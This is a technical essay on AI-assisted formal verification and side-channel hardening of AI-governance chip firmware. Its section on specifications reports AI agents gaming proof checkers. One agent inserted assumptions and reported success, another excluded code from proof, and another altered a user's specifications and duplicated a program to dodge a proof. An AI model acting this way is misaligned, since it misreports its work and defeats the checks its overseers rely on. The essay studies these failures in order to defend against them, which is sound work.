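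The bugs that Mjolnir found in Caliptra and OpenTitan show some of what remained unproved. For example, nobody could have proved that every Caliptra command checks its caller's privileges, because some didn't. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors in Caliptra, but it can't determine which callers should be allowed to use which commands.

These permission rules look like a good first target for AI-written proofs. Each rule is short, and the code that handles a mailbox command is fairly small. The engineers would need a formal list of who may issue which commands, and a mathematical model of the mailbox in which other parts of the chip can change the data at any time. AI could probably then write much of the proof.

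Secure boot would be harder. A proof would have to cover the ROM, the signature check and the later firmware stages, and connect them to the behaviour of the hardware. If the proof assumes that a register locks at start-up, somebody also has to verify the circuit that locks it, for example with an assertion and a model checker. If the firmware proof and the hardware proof describe that register differently, both can be valid while the chip is insecure.

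Engineers have to keep proofs up to date, because parts of a proof may stop working when the firmware or the proof tools change. Liu and colleagues report that CortenMM's engineers had to adapt their proofs to new versions of Verus eight times in six months. A device like flexHEG, with a firmware update about every three months, would need its proofs repaired just as often. AI is well suited to this work because the old proof provides a template and the checker shows exactly where it fails.

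## How would anyone know that the right thing was proved?

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one a regulator needed. As AI writes more of the proofs, more of the remaining risk lies in the specification and its assumptions. In one large AI project, tests found errors in firmware-style code that had passed every proof check. Several remedies help, but each misses some kinds of error, so a mechanism that rivals have to trust would need most of them.

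### A valid proof that lets the owner cheat

Suppose an engineer's only rule for the licence block is that the counter may rise only when the block receives a validly signed licence. The firmware checks every signature, an AI writes a proof that the firmware follows the rule, and the checker accepts it. The owner buys one licence for a million operations, records the message and sends it to the chip a thousand times. The signature is genuine every time, so the counter rises by a billion without the chip breaking the rule. The engineer forgot to require freshness, meaning that each licence must contain the chip's current random number.

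This omission can be much harder to see. The theorem in the previous section was U ≤ G, where U is the number of operations performed and G is the total granted by accepted licences, counting each licence once. If an engineer instead defines G as the total over all accepted messages, every replay raises C and G by the same amount. C + U ≤ G then holds even for firmware that accepts old licences, and the theorem is still written U ≤ G. A reviewer who read the theorem but not the definition of G would miss the error. A test for vacuous assertions would miss it too, because the rule does constrain the firmware.

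Assumptions can fail too. The proof assumes that random numbers never repeat. If the generator produces the same sequence after each power failure, the owner can cut the power and reuse old licences, even though the proof is still valid.

### What got past 49,280 proof obligations

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software in SPARK, the language NVIDIA uses for some of its firmware. The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote several network protocols, along with hash functions, encryption, digital signatures and certificate handling, which a licence check or attestation would also need. A human supervisor chose between approaches and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

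The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and SPARK's tools proved all 49,280 obligations, which are the individual claims that the code and its contracts generate. Both totals include a lookup table that a person wrote, with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations. For most modules, the agents proved only that the code has no run-time errors. For the hash functions, AES encryption, one key-exchange function and some message parsing, they proved that the code computes the right result. A licence check depends on a signature scheme, and none of the signature schemes has a full proof that its code computes the right result.

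Two defects passed every proof. The first was in the agent's implementation of FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. The encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest size. It also matched the official test values for that size, and only the test values for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

The second was in SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent had to derive keys by joining four values and hashing the result, but it swapped two of them:

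- Required: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- Written: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The opening exchange still worked because it doesn't use these keys. The first encrypted packet then failed against OpenSSH, a separate implementation of the protocol. Nobody had specified the order of the values, so no proof obligation covered it.

A third failure came from the agent's attempts to pass the check. When it couldn't prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it inserted commands that made the prover assume them, and reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and banned it. The agent later began excluding whole sections of code from proof. Philipp could not ban that outright, because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside SPARK.

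Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than proving comparable code by hand. The estimate is based on one comparison, in which a junior developer needed about six weeks for FrodoKEM and the supervisor needed about six hours.

Governance firmware would lack the checks that caught both defects. FrodoKEM has official test values and SSH has independent implementations, but a new licence protocol has neither. Someone would have to write a second implementation from the specification just to test the first.

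### Assumptions that look like proofs

Verus, the proof tool for Rust described earlier, has an `assume` statement that makes it accept a claim without proof. Engineers use it to postpone difficult steps. But one such line at the end of the function that accepts licences would "prove" the licence block's main condition:

```rust
assume(count + used <= granted);
```

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) studied how often agents do this. They asked agents to specify and verify a doubly linked list, a data structure in which each element records the elements before and after it. In one long session with Claude, the number of `assume` statements fell from 75 to 11. At that point Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors, although nobody had proved that the links between elements matched the list they were meant to represent.

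They then wrote instructions telling agents to minimise assumptions and never to weaken a specification to make a proof succeed. The table shows the results for three versions of the instructions. An unproved lemma here is one that Verus accepts without checking a proof.

| List version | Model and setting | `assume` statements | Unproved lemmas | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 10 min |
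| Index | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 50 min |
| Index | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 40 min |
| Index | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 20 min |
| Standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 min |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 min |

The last two runs have no `assume` statements, but they accept without proof most of the operations that change the list. A regulator who searched only for the word `assume` would miss this. Even a count of zero in both columns doesn't show that a run proved the right thing. The 50-minute run proved that every item is reachable, but its specification puts few constraints on the order of the items, so code that put a new item in the wrong place might still pass.

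The two clean runs are encouraging because they used the strongest model in the study. But they are only two runs on one data structure, and Antoneac and colleagues themselves judged the quality of the specifications.

### Specifying a count across many chips

A real governance rule is harder to specify than a licence block. In *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the technical part of the flexHEG report series, a scheme for counting the operations behind a large AI model shows how many details matter. All data entering or leaving an AI chip passes through an "interlock", which keeps a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data it holds. The scheme has four steps:

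1. The operator turns the chip off for long enough to clear its memory, then on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends its whole log first.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If both logs contain the same session, it keeps the larger count.

The total for a piece of data is the sum of all the counts in the log. Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B's result would arrive with a total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add its 2,000 again and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct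 total of 3,000. A log for a million chips takes up only about 30 megabytes.

A natural theorem is that the log never undercounts. Let L<sub>i</sub>(s) be the count that chip i has recorded for session s. Let F<sub>i</sub>(s) be the number of operations that session s had really performed by the last moment it could have influenced chip i's data. The theorem is:

L<sub>i</sub>(s) ≥ F<sub>i</sub>(s) for every chip i and session s.

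When chip i receives data from chip j, the true number becomes at most the larger of F<sub>i</sub>(s) and F<sub>j</sub>(s), and the log keeps the larger of L<sub>i</sub>(s) and L<sub>j</sub>(s). So if the theorem held for both chips before the message, it holds for chip i afterwards.

This proof is valid, but it assumes that the log and the data leave the chip at the same instant. A large transfer takes time, and the sender could keep computing and include new results in the later part. Petrie and Aarne's interlock accounts for this by adding an allowance to the count before the transfer and stopping the transfer if the chip exceeds it. An engineer who modelled messages as instantaneous could prove the theorem for a design without the allowance, but the real chips would undercount.

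The specification must define how to count operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading hardware counters, scanning the programs that the chip runs or estimating from power use, and these methods can give different totals for the same work. The specification must also settle whether multiplying two numbers and adding a third is one operation or two, which can double the total, and whether 8-bit arithmetic counts the same as 32-bit. The scheme counts everything that could have influenced the data, including unrelated work on the same chips, but it can miss wasted work, such as failed attempts at producing training data that the chip never sends on. Its total may therefore differ from the amount that a law limits as "computation used for training".

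An owner could split one large training run into several that each look small, because results brought in from outside the linked chips, for instance on a disk, can arrive without a log. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock record a hash of outside data. Either an auditor would have to confirm that people produced the data, or evidence would have to show that it existed months earlier. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. But ten runs need only nine restarts, or 27 months of waiting. A formal proof would have caught this error. The scheme also permits small amounts of unexplained data, and a proof would not have determined how much to allow.

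A restart sets the chip's count to zero, which is safe only if nothing from the old session survives. Turning off the power clears the memory, but developers regularly save copies of a model to disk during training. If the chip can reload such a copy without its log, the chip's owner can train a model up to the limit, restart, and continue training it with the count back at zero. In the scheme, exported data "can" include a signed log. To prevent this, the specification would have to require the log or treat a copy without one as outside data.

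**Updates.** FlexHEG accepts new firmware if at least k of n named parties sign it, and an update may change who those parties are. A theorem that k of the original parties approved the current firmware could therefore become false even though everyone followed the rules. The specification must also define what happens to a count in progress when the new firmware counts differently. Each licence could force owners to install updates by specifying the oldest acceptable firmware version and expiring after a set time. But if the chip measures that time in clock cycles, an owner could save permitted operation for later by leaving the chip unused.

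AI could help find such questions, but the parties to an agreement would have to answer many of them. For example, whether 8-bit arithmetic counts in full affects which country's chips and methods the limit favours.

### Review by people

The most direct remedy is for experts to read the specification. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) recommends keeping the statements that matter separate from the proofs, so that any change to them stands out. He had an agent write a small logic solver in Rocq together with its proofs. The agent changed his specifications, assumed lemmas without proving them, and once duplicated his whole program to avoid proving that a revision was correct. The changed statements were hard to spot among thousands of lines of new proof.

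This separation would also save a regulator a lot of reading. The specification of the licence block might take a page, while its proofs could take thousands of lines that only a checker needs to read. But a short statement can still be hard to get right. The central invariant of Spiwack's solver was about 50 lines long, and he forgot parts of it, despite having a doctorate in the field.

Expert review of published code can fail as well. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries whose developers advertised formal verification. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and one of them caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi went looking for problems in particular libraries, so these figures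 are not a failure rate. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes only "several bugs" over nine years of use in another verified library, HACL*, which has about 135,000 lines of generated code.

### Testing the specification itself

Engineers can also test a specification as if it were a program, by giving it valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs. It should accept the valid inputs and right outputs and reject the others. For the licence block, one test would pair the same licence presented twice with a counter that rose both times. A specification that omitted the freshness requirement would wrongly accept this result.

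Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used such tests in *Verus-SpecGym* to measure how well AI writes specifications. They asked agents to specify 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, then ran the specifications on official tests and on cases that contestants had devised to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro specified 77.8% of the problems correctly, other leading models 51.1–57.8%, and open models 21.5–25.5%. Newer models would probably do better. Typical mistakes were leaving out a condition on the inputs and accepting wrong outputs, even on problems that the tested models could code correctly.

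Asking another AI to read the specification was less reliable than running it against tests, and the AI missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. The tests worked so well partly because thousands of contestants had an incentive to find awkward cases, so a new governance mechanism would need its own attackers to find such cases.

### Planting errors

Engineers can also test a specification by breaking the code on purpose. If the broken code still passes verification, the specification may be too weak. Suppose the licence firmware correctly discards used random numbers, but the specification doesn't require it to. If an engineer deleted the line that discards them, the code would still pass verification, revealing the missing requirement.

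Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) automated this in *MutDafny* for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. Their tool makes 40 kinds of small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement. They ran it on 794 programs, examined 284 of the changes that passed verification, and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of the code they examined by hand. Many changes that pass are harmless because the program still behaves the same, so someone has to check each one.

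Planted errors can't reveal a requirement that is missing from both the code and the specification. If the firmware never checked freshness, the tool would have no check to delete. This is a serious limit when one AI writes both, since it may omit the same requirement from each.

### Independent specifications

To catch that error, two people or AI systems can write specifications separately from the same document and compare them. Maji (2026) tried this with the entry criteria of 96 clinical trials in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*. One model turned the criteria into a formal rule, another wrote a program from the same text, and the Dafny verifier checked whether the two matched. When the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did both jobs, the rule and program matched on 59.3% of usable documents. With the newest pair of models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, they matched on only 34.4%,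 and on 42.7% the models had extracted contradictory limits.

Some of this disagreement happened because Maji told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer what the doctors intended. The disagreements are still useful for governance, because each points to a sentence that two readers can interpret differently. Two governments could each formalise a treaty's text, use a proof assistant to compare the results and negotiate over the differences before anyone builds a chip.

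Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence, because both may omit something the treaty never mentions, such as replayed licences. The writers also have to be independent. When Maji gave both models the same list of facts, extracted in advance, they agreed in 50 of 52 cases. In the main experiment, one program passed by calling the other model's rule.

An AI that writes a specification should also not see the code that the specification will be used to check. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that wrongly let faulty code pass. The faulty code had misled the model in more than half of these cases, and in 82% of GPT-5.5's cases. The other specifications were just too weak. Models writing circuit assertions were also sometimes misled by faulty code.

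### From RTL to the layout

A proof about a circuit usually concerns its RTL, but the factory receives a layout. Chip companies connect the two with equivalence checks. One tool pairs each storage element in the RTL with its counterpart in the network of logic gates, and uses a solver to check that the logic feeding both always produces the same value. Another tool then reconstructs a circuit from the shapes in the layout and compares it with the gate network.

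These checks would catch a design tool that accidentally removed the stop switch from a licence block, but not a mistake in the RTL, because the layout would reproduce it. They could also miss a test path that exposes a key, because engineers typically add test circuits after writing the RTL and then run the comparison with test mode turned off. Someone would have to check those circuits separately. Foreign inspectors may also struggle to repeat the comparison, because layouts contain confidential designs that belong to the factory and its suppliers.

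### What rivals can recheck, and what they must still trust

Suppose two governments that distrust each other want to rely on the same governance firmware. The developer publishes the source code, specification, proofs, assumptions and exact versions of all tools. Each government can then do the following on its own computers:

1. Review the specification and the list of assumptions.
2. Search the proofs for claims that the checker accepts without proof, then run the checker.
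3. Compile the source code and compare the hash of the result with the one that chips report through attestation.

A proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it or the AI's owner. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies this approach to cryptographic code. Tools translated the Rust code into Lean, AI systems wrote some of the proofs, and Lean's kernel checked them all. People still designed the specifications and found the loop invariants.

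The list of assumptions is useful only if it is complete. Kobeissi found the same kinds of gap in Amazon's verified cryptography as in the two libraries he criticised, but the projects differed in how systematically they documented the gaps and reran their proofs. In a good example of a precise entry, Lean (2026) states that users of SampCert, a verified privacy library, must trust a custom program that extracts the code, but not Lean's own compiler.

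Proof checkers occasionally have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked, and the bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. According to the newsletter Computer Things, such bugs are much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong. Rivals can reduce this risk by each writing their own checker, which is practical for the small kernels of Lean and Rocq but harder for the large solvers behind SPARK and Verus.

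**Translation and compilation.** If a tool translates Rust into Lean incorrectly, the proof is about a different program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that the verification provided by one such tool, Hax, covers less than it appears to. A compiler can also translate a program incorrectly, and Philipp's was unverified. Two governments that run the same compiler will get the same hash even if the compiler has a bug, so matching hashes don't show that the translation was correct. A verified compiler, such as CompCert for C, would remove most of this risk.

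The code that a verified program depends on can fail too. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified compression program uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on.

The governments also rely on the proof's assumptions about the processor, its registers and its memory. They can verify some of these assumptions in the RTL, but the proof normally doesn't cover voltage, heat or timing.

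**The match between source and chip.** In step 3, the hash comes from the chip's own root of trust. If someone altered the root of trust during manufacture, it could report the expected hash while the chip ran different firmware. The governments can mathematically check everything up to the layout file, but they would need to inspect physical chips to know what the factory made.

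## Can AI find and remove side-channel leaks and fault weaknesses?

A proof about firmware doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip that runs it, and these attacks can work even when the firmware has no bugs. An owner who measures the chip's power use may be able to extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to impersonate the chip. A brief electrical disturbance may make the processor skip the instruction that rejects an unsigned licence.

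So far, AI helps most with analysing measurements. One AI agent ran standard leakage tests on recorded data in about four minutes each. There is much less evidence that AI can predict leaks in an unfinished chip or write code that resists physical attacks. None of the studies below used AI to harden a complete root of trust.

### How engineers test for leaks

A chip's power use depends slightly on the data it handles. Switching a wire takes energy, so engineers often assume that the power a chip uses to process a byte rises with the number of ones in it. A power trace records these variations during one run of a computation, often at thousands of moments.

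The usual leakage test compares two sets of traces. The chip processes the same fixed input for one set and random inputs for the other, with the same key throughout. If its power use doesn't depend on the data, the two sets should have the same average at every moment, apart from noise. For each moment, engineers calculate Welch's t statistic:

t = (m<sub>F</sub> − m<sub>R</sub>) / √(s<sub>F</sub>²/n<sub>F</sub> + s<sub>R</sub>²/n<sub>R</sub>)

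Here m is the average power, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of traces, with F for the fixed set and R for the random set. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

Suppose two sets of traces average 50.3 and 50.0 units at one moment, each with a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 traces in each set, t is 0.3 / √(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 4.2, and the chip passes. With 40,000 traces in each set, t is about 8.5, and the same chip fails. A pass therefore means little unless the laboratory states how many traces it took. Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many traces.

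The threshold is high because each trace has so many moments. When there is no leak, t still passes 4.5 by chance about seven times in a million. With 100,000 independent moments in a trace, about half of all tests would give a false alarm. Laboratories therefore usually repeat the test and look for a leak at the same moment.

A t-test also doesn't measure how easily an attacker could extract the key. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, a 2025 survey, contrasts t-tests with measures such as guessing entropy, which is roughly the number of keys an attacker would still have to try. A regulator would want such a measure too, because a detectable leak may be harmless if exploiting it takes more traces than the chip will ever produce.

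### Masking and how it fails

The main defence is masking, which splits a secret into random shares. To mask a secret bit x, the chip generates a random bit r and stores r and x ⊕ r, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is, so an attacker whose power measurements cover only one share learns nothing about x.

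An attacker can still learn something by combining measurements of both shares, so stronger masking splits the secret into more shares. When the measurements are noisy enough, the number of traces an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares. If each extra share multiplied that number by 100, a leak visible in 10,000 traces without masking would take a million traces to detect with two shares and 100 million with three. This protects the key, but the laboratory also needs far more traces to check the protection.

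The difficult part is computing with shares. Suppose a chip has to multiply two secret bits, a = a<sub>0</sub> ⊕ a<sub>1</sub> and b = b<sub>0</sub> ⊕ b<sub>1</sub>. It can calculate two shares of the result with the help of a fresh random bit r:

c<sub>0</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> ⊕ (a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> ⊕ r)

c<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> ⊕ (a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub> ⊕ r)

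Together, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub> give ab, and no intermediate value in these formulas reveals a or b. But to save space, the software that turns RTL into logic gates may replace the formula for c<sub>0</sub> with the equivalent a<sub>0</sub>(b<sub>0</sub> ⊕ b<sub>1</sub>) ⊕ r, which needs one gate fewer. That circuit has a wire carrying b<sub>0</sub> ⊕ b<sub>1</sub>, which is the secret b. The equivalence check described in the previous section would pass, because both circuits give the same output for every input.

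Masking can also fail without any change to the logic. If r reaches its gate slightly late, the circuit briefly combines a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> with a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> and exposes a value that depends on b. Engineers call this temporary value a glitch. A processor can also leak x by overwriting the share r with the share x ⊕ r in the same register, because the bits that flip are exactly those that are 1 in x.

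Programmers can try to avoid such overwriting, but an out-of-order processor, which rearranges instructions to save time, chooses its own internal registers. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) found that the security of masked software on such processors changed with the clock frequency, and suggested running cryptographic software only at verified frequencies. This is a good reason to keep attestation keys away from a chip's fast general-purpose processors, and to fix the clock frequency of whatever hardware handles them.

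### How OpenTitan checks its masking

OpenTitan's existing checks are the baseline that AI has to improve on. lowRISC, the non-profit company that maintains OpenTitan, describes several tools for use before tape-out, none of which is an AI system.

Engineers first put barriers in the RTL that stop the synthesis software from rearranging masked logic. The formal verification tool CocoAlma then checks that the shares of a secret can't combine anywhere in the resulting gates, even during glitches, and reports where and when any problem occurs. OpenTitan has used CocoAlma or its predecessor since 2020, and lowRISC says later tests on finished chips helped confirm the approach.

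CocoAlma can't check how the masking interacts with the generator that supplies its random bits. OpenTitan checks this with PROLEAD, which simulates the circuit with fixed and random data and looks for statistical differences at every point. Academic researchers used PROLEAD to analyse OpenTitan's AES encryption circuit. The masking passed, but during the analysis they noticed a possible weakness in the design of the random generator. lowRISC replaced the generator and repeated its experiments before the first production tape-out.

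This example suggests using a language model to write a masked circuit and CocoAlma to reject unsafe versions, much as a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs. But people would still need to look for weaknesses that the tool's assumptions don't cover, such as the one experts found in OpenTitan.

### Neural networks that analyse traces

Neural networks can detect leaks that a comparison of averages misses. An evaluator trains a network to predict known secret values from many traces. If the network predicts better than chance on new traces, those traces contain information about the secret.

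The network's average error, or loss, also gives an estimate of how much information each trace leaks. A byte has 256 possible values, so a network that learns nothing gives each one a probability of 1/256 and has a loss of log<sub>2</sub> 256 = 8 bits. If the loss falls to 7.9 bits on new traces, each trace reveals about 0.1 bits, and roughly 80 traces could contain enough information to identify the byte. The 0.1 bits is a minimum estimate, because a better network might extract more. A loss of 8 bits could mean the chip is secure or just that the network is poor.

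Much of the early research used ASCAD, a public dataset of traces from masked AES software. Google researchers later applied the approach to cryptographic hardware in *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023). Recent work is more useful to defenders because its goal is to locate the leak. *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025) presents a method that identifies the points in a trace that reveal secret data, so that engineers can find the operation responsible.

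In *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-Based Side-Channel Analysis*, Karayalcin et al. (2025) examined what networks learn when their performance suddenly improves. They recovered the random masks from the network's internal workings, which showed how it combined the shares. An engineer who knows which leak a network uses can fix that leak, whereas a performance score shows only that a leak exists.

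Public tests still provide little evidence about hardened chips. The 2025 contest at CHES, the main conference on cryptographic hardware, supplied 600,000 electromagnetic traces and asked entrants to recover a byte using as few of them as possible. According to PACE-TL, the target was an unprotected AES program on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer. Noise and poor alignment in the traces made the task harder, but the program did not use masking.

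Language models can do some of the evaluator's routine work. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCA-GPT*, built an agent that follows ISO/IEC 17825, a standard for testing whether cryptographic devices leak secrets. Given a single plain-language instruction, the agent consults a knowledge base made from 155 documents, runs specialised analysis tools, and reports a verdict with the relevant clause and numerical evidence for each test.

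Zhou and colleagues tried it on 13 sets of real measurements covering six cryptographic algorithms on smart cards, microcontrollers and FPGAs:

| Model in SCA-GPT | Successful assessments |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.7% |

An agent without the knowledge base and specialised tools succeeded in none. An assessment took 253 seconds on average, which could save an expert a lot of analysis between design changes. That time excludes preparing the chip and recording its traces, because the measurements already existed. The standard's limits also apply to the agent, since a correctly performed t-test can still miss a leak that appears only when someone combines several shares.

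### Finding leaks before fabrication

Circuits are expensive to change after tape-out, so engineers simulate their power use from the RTL or gate-level design and run leakage tests on the simulated traces. Simulation also lets them examine individual signals, whereas laboratory measurements combine many.

*SPARC* (2026) presents a tool that does this for whole processors and ranks the signals that cause a leak. Its test processors included Ibex, the small core that OpenTitan uses. On Proteus, an out-of-order processor, the tool took less than 25 minutes for AES and about 10 hours for Kyber, a newer algorithm that resists quantum computers. It generated traces eight times as fast as earlier published tools. It also found that masked AES leaked on Proteus because the processor broke the assumptions behind the masking.

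At this speed, engineers could test a change to AES many times a day. An AI agent could use SPARC's ranking to propose a repair, then rerun the test, although *SPARC* doesn't report such an experiment.

Other systems use AI to avoid some of the simulation. *SCAR* (2023) introduced a neural network that takes a graph of a design's RTL and predicts which modules will leak, and a language model that adds protective code to them. NetlistWhisperer, described in the survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), works on logic gates instead of RTL. Several fine-tuned GPT models predict each wire's result in a leakage test, and the system combines their votes because leaky wires are rare. It then generates a masked version of the circuit.

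*POLARIS* (2025) describes simulated leakage tests as very slow on large designs, so a faster method is needed. It also calls earlier deep-learning and language-model estimators inadequate for removing leaks. AI predictions of leakage are probably most useful for choosing which parts of a large chip to simulate first. They are poor evidence that a part is safe, because a missed leak could leave an attestation key exposed for the life of the chip.

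Even accurate simulations leave out some physics. *Gate-Level Side-Channel Leakage Assessment with Architecture Correlation Analysis* (2022) can trace a leak to a single gate, but it excludes leaks from coupling, in which neighbouring wires affect each other. An AI model trained on such simulations would have no examples of these leaks. Better free simulators would let rival governments repeat each other's tests, and *Vogls* (2026) offers one designed for side-channel analysis.

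### Code that takes the same time for every secret

An attacker can learn secrets from a program's timing, even without a power probe. If a program compares a secret code with the user's input and stops at the first wrong byte, the delay reveals how many bytes were right. Constant-time code avoids this by making its running time and memory accesses independent of secret data. In this example, it would compare every byte before answering.

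Small details can break this property. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of questions about computer architecture, includes a program that looks for duplicates in a secret list. The program always runs the same number of loops and uses a constant-time instruction to record the result, but it also contains this line:

```c
cond = (elements[i] == elements[j]) && (i != j);
```

In C, `&&` evaluates the right side only if the left side is true, so the running time can depend on whether two elements match. The benchmark includes a model-written analysis of such code that wrongly describes every operation as running unconditionally. Replacing `&&` with `&` makes the source code evaluate both sides, but a compiler may change that, so someone has to check the machine instructions too.

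Researchers have used language models to patch such leaks in software since at least 2023, when Tol and Sunar published *ZeroLeak*. The 2026 survey also covers LLM4PQC, whose agent turns software for quantum-resistant cryptography into circuit designs. Its prompt casts the agent as a "Lead Cryptographic Engineer" and requires constant-time execution. These instructions may improve the code, but they aren't evidence that it runs in constant time.

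*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Only 23.3% of the 240 programs it collected from three models compiled, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced this to 6.7%. Compilation is probably not the main obstacle now, because agents can run the compiler and correct their errors, as Philipp's did. The more important finding is that successful compilation was a poor indicator of whether the code was secure.

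Reviewing code for these weaknesses is hard for AI as well, and Mjolnir's final reports included none of the seven known hardening fixes in Caliptra. A reviewer might, for example, approve a circuit that clears a secret by setting its register to zero, even though the number of bits that flip then equals the number of ones in the secret. OpenTitan's hardware guidelines, in a copy kept by Google's Open Se Cura project, recommend overwriting secrets with pseudo-random values instead. An AI reviewer would need such rules in its instructions.

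### Values that survive a fault

Fault-resistant code assumes that the processor will sometimes do the wrong thing. According to MIT lecture slides based on the experience of OpenTitan engineers, it is easy to make a processor skip one instruction or to force a register to all zeros or all ones, but hard to force a register to a chosen value.

This explains OpenTitan's unusual values for true and false. With the ordinary 1 and 0, which differ in one bit, a fault that sets the register to all ones would turn a rejected licence into an accepted one, because C treats any number other than zero as true. OpenTitan's *Software APIs* defines these values instead:

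| Meaning | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0x739 | 111 0011 1001 |
| False | 0x1d4 | 001 1101 0100 |
| Bits that differ | 0x6ed | 110 1110 1101 |

A fault would have to flip exactly the eight bits marked 1 in the last row to change false into true. All zeros and all ones are invalid. The two values aren't exact opposites, presumably so that a fault inverting every bit can't swap them. Each value has 11 bits because the processor can load numbers of that size with a single instruction.

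These values don't help if the processor skips the comparison, which is why OpenTitan repeats important checks. In the licence block, the code might look like this:

```c
if (ok == kHardenedBoolTrue) {
  HARDENED_CHECK_EQ(ok, kHardenedBoolTrue);
  counter += grant;
}
```

If a fault makes the processor enter the block when `ok` is false, the second line stops the program before it adds any credit. But without faults, the second check can never fail, so a compiler may remove it as useless, and a conventional correctness proof would still pass without it.

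OpenTitan's start-up code goes further when it checks a stored hash. In a change recorded by Open Se Cura, the check uses eight constants, one for each part of the hash. Combining all eight with the value for false, 0x1d4, produces the value for true, 0x739. Leaving out any one produces neither value, so a single skipped step can't make an invalid hash look valid.

Defences against timing leaks and faults can conflict. For constant-time code, OpenTitan represents true as all ones and false as all zeros, so that the program can use these values to select between two results without a branch. But those are also the values a fault can most easily produce. A programmer, human or AI, has to know which threat matters at each point in the code, so a general instruction to "make this secure" isn't enough.

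### Simulating faults

Tools can test these defences by flipping bits in a simulated chip, but this is difficult because there are so many possible faults. A circuit with 5,000 storage bits that runs for 20,000 cycles has 100 million possible single-bit faults and about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> pairs of them.

OpenTitan uses both exhaustive formal analysis and simulation to find fault weaknesses. SYNFI turns a circuit and a possible fault into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the fault can change the output without setting off an alarm. Another formal method analyzed the paired processor cores that OpenTitan runs in lockstep to detect errors. It identified weak points in the hardware, then simulated faults there to test whether they affected software. lowRISC used this second method to find and fix a vulnerability before tape-out.

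lowRISC also modified the simulator Verilator to flip bits during a run. It saves the chip's state and returns to it for the next fault, so it doesn't have to start from the beginning each time. Engineers can run the same experiment on the simulator and on a physical chip, then use the simulator to see what happened inside. *InjectV* (2026) extends fault simulation to complete RISC-V systems.

AI's contribution is still mostly a proposal, but one useful experiment seems feasible. Mjolnir currently can't test for missing fault defences, but MacDonald and colleagues already have it run circuit tests in ordinary Verilator. If it could also use a version that flips bits, an agent could report a missing check, show a simulated fault that gets past the code, add the check and repeat the fault. Access may be an obstacle, because lowRISC reserves some of its fault tools for OpenTitan's paying members.

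A successful repair would show resistance only to the simulated faults. Real disturbances can affect many neighbouring bits at once, and the simulator doesn't predict which combinations will occur on a particular chip.

### What still needs a laboratory

Engineers can measure leaks on an FPGA before tape-out, as OpenTitan always does. But lowRISC found these tests slow and sometimes hard to reproduce, because small changes in how the FPGA implements the design can change the results. It doesn't test faults on FPGAs, because an FPGA's response to a physical disturbance isn't a reliable guide to the final chip's response.

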